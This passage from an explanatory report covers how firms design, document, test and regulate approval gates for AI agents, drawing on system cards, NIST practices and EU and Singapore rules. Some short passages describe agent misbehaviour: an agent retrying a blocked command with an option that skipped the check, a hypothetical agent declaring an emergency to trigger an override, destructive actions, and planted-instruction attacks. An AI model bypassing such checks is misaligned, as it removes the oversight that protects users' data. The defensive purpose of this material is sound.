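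Any administrator should therefore be able to tighten a gate alone and explain it later. NIST and two other US agencies take a similar view in their incident response practices for AI agents, published on 16 October 2026. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies want organisations to be able to block or stop an agent quickly, and to start or resume work only when their leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that organisations should confirm containment before agents resume work. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but the reasoning applies equally to a firm that uses one.

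Anthropic can tighten the gate quickly with a remote switch that returns new sessions to manual mode. Once a session has detected the shutdown, auto mode stays off until that session ends, so even if Anthropic turns the reviewer back on, the user has to start a new session to get it.

However, more human approval isn't always safer. In Anthropic's study, the model caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Switching from the model to human reviewers makes sense if someone has found a reliable way past the model, but doing so for an ordinary fault could let more harmful actions through. A firm worried about one kind of action, such as deleting volumes, would do better to add a "deny" rule for it, which takes effect immediately and needs no reviewer.

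If the firm adds an emergency gate after every accident and never removes any, people will face more prompts and probably read them less closely. Each emergency gate should have a review date, when the firm either keeps it or loosens it by the slow route.

### Emergency overrides

NIST's catalogue includes an audited override for cases when an organisation can't wait for the usual approval. It lets only certain roles bypass an automatic control, under conditions the organisation has set in advance, and it leaves a record. NIST's examples are a threat to human life and an event that threatens the organisation's critical work. NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people to approve an action when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

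Most emergencies involving an agent don't need an override. If the rule is "ask", the engineer on duty can approve the action. If it is "deny", the engineer may be able to do the work by hand without changing the agent's gate. An override is mainly useful when the firm requires two approvals and the second person is asleep.

Suppose a full disk stops the customer database at 2 a.m. The quickest fix is to let the agent delete several hundred old archives, but the firm requires two approvals for that. To override the rule, the engineer passes a stronger identity check, types a reason and gets permission for the agent to delete that kind of file on that machine for the next 30 minutes. The software notifies the second approver immediately. The next working day, someone other than the engineer compares what the agent deleted with the reason given. The agent must not be able to start an override,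 because an agent that treats refusals as obstacles might decide that a full disk is an emergency.

The time limit works only if the software can enforce it. As of September 2026, Anthropic's console was a poor tool for this, because running copies of Claude Code checked for new settings only once an hour. A 30-minute override could take up to an hour to reach the engineer's session unless the engineer restarted it. The override could also last about 90 minutes on someone else's machine. A temporary access token from the storage system would be much better because it expires at a fixed time.

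The firm should also count its overrides. A team that uses one every week has an ordinary need that the rules don't meet, and should request a permanent change.

### The record and the way back

Organisations can get audit records of changes to their Anthropic console settings by contacting their account team. The table compares what those records contain, according to the September documentation, with what the firm would want to know a year later about the scratch-volume change.

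| What the firm needs | Example | In Anthropic's audit events |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change, and from where | The administrator's account and laptop | Yes |
| Old and new values | No rule for the scratch-deletion program, then "allow" | Yes, as references |
| Reason | 1,200 prompts last quarter, six refusals | Not listed |
| Approver | The head of data storage | Not listed |
| Test results | 300 new deletions, none refused | Not listed |
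| Expiry date | 90 days after release | Not listed |

The listed entries show who loosened a gate and how it was set before. They can't show whether the administrator had permission, so the firm has to keep the other entries in its own change system and link them to the listed ones. Without that link, an investigator can't tell an approved exception from an unapproved change.

Codex lets administrators attach a justification to a command rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, the justification is to require review before the agent changes a project's history. This helps anyone who later wonders whether the gate still matters. But the note doesn't explain why someone removed a gate, because administrators' command rules can only require a prompt or forbid a command. If an administrator deletes the rule, the note presumably disappears from the policy too.

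The administrator can use the old value to restore the setting, but that doesn't bring back any lost volumes, so the firm needs to keep the copies for longer than people usually take to notice a loss. If the team looks at its results only once a month, 14 days is too short. The old setting may also take a while to return everywhere. Claude Code applies most updates to running sessions, but a laptop that can't reach the server keeps using its saved settings.

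### Checking for drift

Settings on individual machines can move away from the policy without anyone requesting a change, a problem administrators call drift. This can happen when employees save "don't ask again" rules or when a machine misses an update. OpenAI advises administrators to compare local settings files with the managed policy periodically and to keep the policy under change control.

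Claude Code has a diagnostic command that shows whether a machine loaded the organisation's console settings, found none, failed to fetch them or skipped the fetch. In the last two cases, it also shows the cause. Firms can also have Claude Code run a small program, called a hook, that logs edits to local settings files. The hook doesn't run when settings arrive from the console or when device management software changes a policy, so a firm that relied on it alone would see employees' changes but miss most of those made by administrators.

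Checking a few machines by hand isn't enough. If six of 200 laptops have drifted and an administrator inspects 20 at random, the chance of missing all six is slightly over 50%. Software can compare the files on all 200 every night, but it can't easily show that the gate works. Somebody should therefore occasionally ask the agent to delete a worthless test volume that isn't labelled as scratch and see whether the prompt appears.

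NIST's suggested responses to an unauthorised change include alerting staff, restoring the approved settings and halting the system. If a local setting is looser than the policy, the software can restore the policy's setting at once, because that only tightens a gate. If the local setting is stricter, somebody may have tightened it after a near miss that they never reported, and the administrator should ask them before loosening it.

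## What is documented and tested before deployment

An administrator checking for drift has to compare each machine with a written policy. Without one, the nearest substitute is the settings file. It shows that deleting a volume requires approval, but not who may give it, who may remove the requirement, or whether anyone has seen the prompt appear.

### What a complete gating policy contains

A policy for one agent can fit on a page. Here is one for the storage agent, with invented details.

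| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Gated actions | Deleting a storage volume, or more than 50 files in an hour |
| Default | "Ask", except for the scratch-deletion program, which runs without a prompt |
| Lock | An explicit "ask" rule in managed settings, which employees can't loosen |
| Approvers | The data storage team, but never the person who gave the agent the task |
| Who may change the gate | Any administrator may tighten it; the head of data storage and a second administrator must both agree to loosen it |
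| Behaviour on failure | The agent doesn't start without a policy; a request lapses after an hour without an answer |
| Known gaps | Scheduled jobs can delete volumes without a prompt |
| Test results | The date, the versions of the agent and model, and the counts of missed and needless stops |
| Review date | In 90 days, or sooner if the model or the product's built-in default changes |

The default and the lock need separate entries because an approval prompt looks the same whether it is locked or comes only from the product's built-in default.

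People have the most reason to leave known gaps out of the documentation, because the gaps make the gate look weak. But the rest of the firm needs to know about them to decide where to add other safeguards. For example, if the storage team knows that scheduled jobs can delete volumes without an approval prompt, it can set the storage system itself to delay deletions.

### What OpenAI has measured

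AI companies publish some of this information in system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests the company ran before release. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025) is an early example that covers approval. Operator was an agent that used a web browser by reading screenshots and controlling a cursor and keyboard.

OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator was supposed to refuse the riskiest tasks, such as buying shares, and to ask for approval before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

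OpenAI also measured how often the agent made mistakes without these safeguards. On 100 tasks like those OpenAI expected from users, the agent made 13 mistakes. A user could reverse eight of them within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these worse mistakes could be from about 2% to 11%.

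In a test of 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, the model, after training, issued a confirmation request in 92% of the cases that required one. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The figures are so close that OpenAI probably counted a mistake as prevented once the model had issued a request.

But the user also has to notice the mistake. The reduction in risk is roughly the share of risky actions the model asks about, multiplied by the share of mistakes the user then catches. If users caught 59.6%, the rate at which Yan's participants blocked overreach, the reduction would be 55%. If they did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, it would be about 13%. Operator's questions were in plain language, so 55% is probably closer, but that is still far from 90%.

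The confirmations also depended on the model's training, so about one risky action in 12 could go ahead without the user being asked. On sensitive sites such as email services, OpenAI added "watch mode", which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. Software can enforce this pause every time, but it can't detect whether the user is reading.

The March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 reports separate tests for destructive actions and confirmations. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

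| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids accidental destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Reverses its own changes perfectly after a long task | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Preserves the user's work while doing so | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The second and third rows cover deliberately difficult cases, in which an agent has to clean up a workspace that users or other agents are also changing. GPT-5.3-Codex has the best score in the first row and the worst in the other two, so a firm that chose a model by the first score alone would have picked the one most likely to destroy a colleague's work in these cases.

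These tests measure how often the model would do harm if nothing stopped it, which corresponds to p in the decision rule. A firm can't use the scores directly as p, because OpenAI chose hard cases and most real tasks are easier. The scores do suggest that long clean-up jobs need a gate more than short ones, even with a newer model.

OpenAI tested how reliably GPT-5.4 asks for confirmation during computer use and reported scores of 1.00 for financial transactions, 1.00 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for everything else. GPT-5.2 Thinking had the same scores. OpenAI used a new version of the test, so the 0.94 isn't comparable with Operator's 92%. The scores of 1.00 may have been rounded up from a figure such as 0.996, and the system card doesn't give the number of tasks.

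The card doesn't separate results under OpenAI's confirmation policy from results under a developer's, so a developer who writes a new policy should test how well the model follows it.

Unnecessary requests for confirmation get less attention. Neither card reports how often the model makes them during computer use. OpenAI tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in a sample of ordinary conversations, but groups it with deceptive behaviour.

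OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tests, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. A firm deciding where to put a gate also needs to know how often the model takes harmful actions. In the earlier example of a $50,000 loss and a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes, an approval prompt is worth $250 if one action in 100 is harmful, but $2.50 if one in 10,000 is.

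### Google, Anthropic and what the cards leave out

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) describes a safety system that can block an action or require confirmation. Google also trained the model itself to recognise high-stakes actions and to follow a developer's instructions to ask before taking them.

The card gives no measured rate for either layer, but it does report the model's scores on several tests of task completion, including 69.0% on one that involves real websites. A developer can therefore compare the model's skill with its competitors', but can't tell how often it would ask for approval before making a payment.

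Google DeepMind also writes that confirmation may come from "a developer or user". These can be different people, and it isn't clear from the card whether Google would accept a developer's program confirming a payment on behalf of a customer who never saw it.

Anthropic's most useful figures for this purpose are in its engineering post on auto mode, which reports how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions and how often it blocks actions needlessly. A firm needs both rates because lowering one can raise the other.

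The confirmation sections of these system cards don't explain whether an administrator can lock the policy or what happens if the policy never reaches the model. GPT-5.4's comes closest, because it names who can set a policy. A reasonable explanation for the omission is that a system card describes a model at its release, while the lock is part of a product that may change several times a month. But buyers then have to combine the card with the product's documentation, and the two may describe different versions.

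### Thirty products compared

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information available as of 31 December 2025 on 30 widely used agents. They recorded 45 items for each agent, including approval requirements, monitoring and ways to stop it.

Approval requirements differed a lot between products. Three command-line agents required confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents required confirmation only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, worked by itself once the user gave it a task, and the user couldn't easily intervene before it finished.

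A default could also be less protective than it sounded. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, required approval for its agents' actions by default, but agents that started automatically, for example when a customer record changed, could run in the background without it.

Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once, so a manager who suspects a problem with one job will probably wait longer than they should to stop it.

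Public information had the largest gaps on safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight items on safety, evaluation and social impact for each of 30 agents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Only Claude Code had some information on all eight items.

Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself rather than its underlying model. One of these, the Google card, gives no confirmation rate, so even a product that counts as well documented may lack the figure that matters most for an approval gate.

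The index is a limited guide to the gates themselves. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and didn't test any agent's behaviour, so a product with no documented stop option may still have one. Only four companies sent substantive corrections. Its data are also almost a year old and predate Anthropic's change of default.

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* attributes part of the problem to the number of companies involved. One company makes the model, another builds an agent on it and a third deploys the agent, so no one is clearly responsible for testing the whole system. Usually only the third company knows which volume holds the customer database, so it has to write its own policy for the approval gate, however good the published cards are.

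### How OpenAI uses Codex itself

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described how it runs its coding agent, Codex, inside the company. The table compares that account with the entries of a complete policy.

| Entry | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Gated actions | Leaving the sandbox, reaching unfamiliar websites, and certain commands |
| Lock | No session without a sandbox; web searches only from OpenAI's stored copies of pages |
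| Approvers | The model reviewer for low-risk requests, and for high-risk ones that the user has clearly authorised; otherwise the user |
| Who may change the gate | Administrators set requirements that users can't override, but the account names no roles |
| Behaviour on failure | Not covered |
| Known gaps | Not covered |
| Test results | Not covered |
| Review date | Not covered |

This article is for the public, so OpenAI may well keep the missing entries in internal documents. The article is still more specific than most companies' accounts because it quotes from the actual settings.

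The network rules make sensible use of all three permission outcomes. Codex can reach expected sites without asking, can't reach certain blocked sites, and by default must get approval for any other site. Engineers can also run some common read-only commands outside the sandbox without a prompt, and each rule allowing this includes a written reason.

A firm that copies the extracts should check which file each setting is in. The limit on sandbox modes is in the requirements file. The choice of the model as reviewer and the instructions for exporting logs are in the ordinary configuration file, so they are only defaults unless an administrator pins them elsewhere. The extracts also don't restrict the approval policy, so employees of a firm that used only these lines could still choose "never", although the locked sandbox would limit the damage.

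OpenAI logs users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and connections that the network rules allow or block. An ordinary security log would show only what a program did, such as deleting a file. When security software reports that Codex has done something unusual, a second AI agent reads OpenAI's logs to work out what the user asked for and who or what approved the action, then passes its analysis to the security team.

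OpenAI uses the same logs to see how often its network rules block a request or trigger a prompt, and where the rules need adjusting. A firm can also do this before deployment to find out how many prompts its employees will face. Otherwise, it may learn this only after employees start looking for a way to remove the prompts.

### Planting dangerous requests

The most direct test of a gate is to send it actions it should stop, mixed with ordinary ones it should let through. For the storage agent, the firm can create disposable volumes in a test account and mix 200 dangerous requests in with 2,000 ordinary ones. These figures are invented.

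Testers should send most requests directly to the software that enforces the rules. If they only ask the agent to do something dangerous, the model may refuse before the gate has to act, and the test would appear to pass even with the gate switched off.

Suppose the gate holds 188 of the 200 dangerous requests, or 94%, and needlessly holds 60 of the 2,000 ordinary ones, or 3%.

| Dangerous request | Planted | Held | Missed |
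|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume with the usual command | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Deleting many files one at a time | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Deleting through a web request to the provider | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Deletion by a helper agent | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The 94% depends on how many requests of each kind the testers happened to include. Ten of the 12 misses were web requests, which is how PocketOS lost its volume. The gate missed a quarter of the web requests in the test. The firm should fix this at the storage provider, for example with a token that can't delete volumes, and then repeat the test.

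The 3% rate of needless stops also looks better than it is. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous in real use, 100,000 requests will include 100 dangerous ones, and the gate will hold about 94 of them. It will also hold about 2,997 of the 99,900 ordinary requests. Only about one prompt in 33 will then concern a dangerous action, which is likely to cause approval fatigue.

Needless stops also cost money. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. It put human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent, about three times the cost of the model. Pan wants banks to collect evidence on whether each checkpoint catches serious problems or only adds delay. MongoDB has an interest in fewer checkpoints because it sells to firms building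 agents, but this evidence would also show where a checkpoint needs a better reviewer.

To measure how many dangerous requests are stopped, the firm has to test the approvers as well as the gate. It can plant test requests in the approvers' normal queue and connect them to something harmless. If the gate holds 94% of dangerous requests for approval and the approvers refuse half of those, the firm stops 47%. A policy that reported only the 94% would be misleading.

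Past failures make good test cases. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 planted-instruction attacks that had worked on earlier versions of the model. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time with no safeguards, 47% when written instructions to the model were the only safeguard, and 23% against the final version. The 47% success rate is another reason not to rely on instructions.

The people who write the rules can fit them to the test. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI warns that its tests of planted instructions come from the same data it used for training, so they don't show how the model would handle new attacks. A firm can reduce this problem by having someone who didn't write the rules write a quarter of the planted requests and keep them hidden until the final test.

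### Recording decisions without enforcing them

To measure how often the gate will interrupt real work, the firm can record the gate's decisions for a few weeks without enforcing them, as in the trial of the scratch-volume rule. Planted requests can't measure this, because the testers choose the mix of requests. Leaving the gate unenforced is safe only if another control, such as the existing approval prompt or a sandbox, still protects the data.

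This kind of trial measures needless stops well but is poor at finding missed ones, because nobody knows which of the actions the gate would have allowed were dangerous until something goes wrong. Somebody therefore has to check a sample of those actions by hand.

A trial without enforcement also can't show what the agent does after a refusal, because every action goes ahead and the agent never has to look for another way to finish its task. An agent in Anthropic's incident log retried a blocked command with an option that skipped the check, which such a trial would not have revealed. The firm should therefore follow the trial with a few days of real enforcement in a test environment. Afterwards, it has to remember to turn enforcement on and use a planted request to confirm that it works.

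### Breaking things on purpose

The entry for behaviour on failure is a guess until someone tests it. Tests for the storage agent's example policy might be as follows.

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Start the agent on a new laptop that can't reach the policy server | The agent doesn't start |
| Cut the connection in the middle of a session | The gate stays on |
| Put a typing error in the "ask" rule | The gate stays on, or the agent doesn't start |
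| Leave a request unanswered for an hour | The request lapses and the volume remains |
| Restart the agent while a request is waiting | The deletion doesn't run without an answer |
| Approve a request from the account of the person who set the task | The software rejects the approval |

Some products will fail some of these tests by design. Claude Code, for example, skips invalid permission rules, so the third test could end with no approval gate on deletions. The firm would then have to record the known gap and check each new policy file for errors before releasing it.

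The last test is easy to forget and may be the hardest to pass, because many agents show the approval prompt to whoever is using them. If the firm wants someone else to approve deletions, it may have to build that step or move the approval to the storage system.

### Checking the lock on a real machine

A policy that is correct in the administrator's console may not have reached the laptop where the agent runs. Anthropic advises administrators to check one machine before releasing a policy to the rest. If Claude Code's status command lists no managed source, no policy has reached the machine. If it shows a different source from the one the administrator used, a higher-ranked source has replaced the policy.

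The status line shows that a policy arrived, but not that it works as its author intended. The tester should sign in as an employee without administrator rights and try to weaken the approval gate with every control the product offers. They should then ask the agent to delete a disposable volume and check whether the approval prompt appears.

One of the test machines should have a session that was open before the change. According to Anthropic, a session left open for weeks can lag behind a new policy. Administrators can require a minimum version of Claude Code, but this only prevents an old version from starting and doesn't end a session already running.

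A lock can also stop work that the firm wanted to allow. For example, Anthropic's Cowork gives itself permission to write in the folder a user has connected. That permission disappears if an administrator makes Claude Code ignore all but the managed permission rules. In sessions that ask before edits, Cowork can't display the prompt, so the agent reports every write as blocked. A managed rule that allows the folder fixes this. An administrator who had tested only in the terminal would not learn about the problem until colleagues reported it.

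All these results apply only to the tested combination of model, product version and settings. The firm should repeat at least the planted requests and the check on a real machine whenever any of the three changes. For products that update weekly, this is practical only if most of the tests are automated.

### Who can refuse deployment

Someone has to read the test results and have the authority to stop a release, but AI companies' system and model cards describe the testers in more detail than the release decisions. For Operator, OpenAI first had its own staff test the model without safeguards, then recruited outside testers in 20 countries to try to get past the safeguards it had added. Google DeepMind had evaluators from outside the development team assess its computer-use model, and carried out ethics and safety reviews before release. Its card doesn't mention whether any of the evaluators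 or reviewers could have stopped the release.

AI companies do sometimes hold back their own work. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that preparing GPT-6 Astra for release required stronger protections against unauthorised actions. It had also paused a large training run in connection with new safety and security requirements, and restarted it on 28 August. But a company may also decide not to pause, and outsiders can't easily tell whose objection would have been enough to make it do so.

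For the storage agent, the head of data storage is a good choice because that person is accountable for lost data and doesn't gain from faster clean-ups. The firm should set the pass marks before testing begins. It might require the gate to hold every planted deletion of the customer database and interrupt no more than 2% of ordinary requests. The gate in the example would fail the second requirement and possibly the first. If the firm sets the marks after the tests, it will probably be more willing to accept the example's results of 94% and 3%.

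The right to refuse must also hold under deadline pressure. If the head of data storage refuses and the chief executive deploys the agent anyway, the policy should require a signed record of the decision and who made it. This won't prevent a bad deployment, but few executives will want to sign such a record casually.

### What the law requires

The main rules in the EU and Singapore differ in whether firms have to follow them.

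| Rule | Binding? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts |
| Guidelines on AI risk from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Not law, but MAS expects financial institutions to meet them | In two phases, from October 2027 and October 2028 |
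| SAFR, a framework for financial agents that MAS published | No | A proposal from July 2026 |
| IMDA's framework for agentic AI | No | Voluntary guidance since January 2026 |

None of these sets a binding rule on who may loosen an approval gate. The EU's rules on changes to a system come closest.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to the dates in the table, and a firm should check the current text of the Act before planning around either date. An agent that tidies a small firm's storage would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

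Suppose instead that a bank uses an agent to assess individuals' loan applications, which is a high-risk use. The agent's developer, which the Act calls the provider, designed it so that a loan officer must confirm every refusal. After a year, the bank wants to drop that step for loans under €1,000.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a provider could comply in some cases with good monitoring and a stop button. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some policing and border control uses.

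Article 26 covers the bank, which the Act calls the deployer. The bank has to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also has to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the instructions require a loan officer to confirm refusals, the bank can't simply turn the confirmation off.

The change might also be a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the provider relied on the confirmation step to meet Article 14, which requires human oversight, removing that step could well qualify. The bank could then take on the provider's legal duties, including a new assessment of the whole system.

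The provider can avoid much of this trouble through its documentation. Annex IV of the Act requires the technical file to include an assessment of the oversight measures, any changes planned in advance, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If the provider had tested the agent without confirmation for loans under €1,000 and included that option in its original assessment, the bank's change would count as planned in advance. There are therefore also legal reasons to have a gating policy that states in advance how far a gate may be loosened and by whom.

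Singapore's MAS is less prescriptive. Its guidelines of 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Boards and senior managers have to set clear responsibilities, and the expected controls include testing, human oversight and change management. Breaking an MAS guideline isn't an offence in itself, but MAS can count it against an institution when judging how risky the institution is.

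The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that each institution also needs an inventory of its AI systems, listing the approved uses of each system and the people accountable for it. The inventory and risk assessments come in the first phase, and testing, monitoring and human control in the second. An institution could use this inventory to name the person who may relax each approval gate, although MAS lets institutions decide how to divide responsibility.

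MAS holds an institution accountable for AI that it buys as well as AI that it builds, so a bank is still accountable if an AI company changes a default and the bank's agent stops asking for approval. The Business Times reports that an institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing an outside service whose risks it can't bring within its limits. A bank can only respond to a changed default if it notices the change, so its policy should make somebody responsible for reading the product's release notes.

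SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime) deals with approval gates more directly. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it covers what an agent may do, how software should assess a proposed action before it runs, and which records to keep. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* adds that it covers when a person should step in. Baker McKenzie stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of future rules. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance the industry needs for agents.

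IMDA's framework applies beyond finance. It recommends that organisations decide in advance which steps need human approval, test their agents before deployment and check regularly that the oversight still works. The framework is voluntary, but it is the only one of the four that clearly applies to the storage agent.
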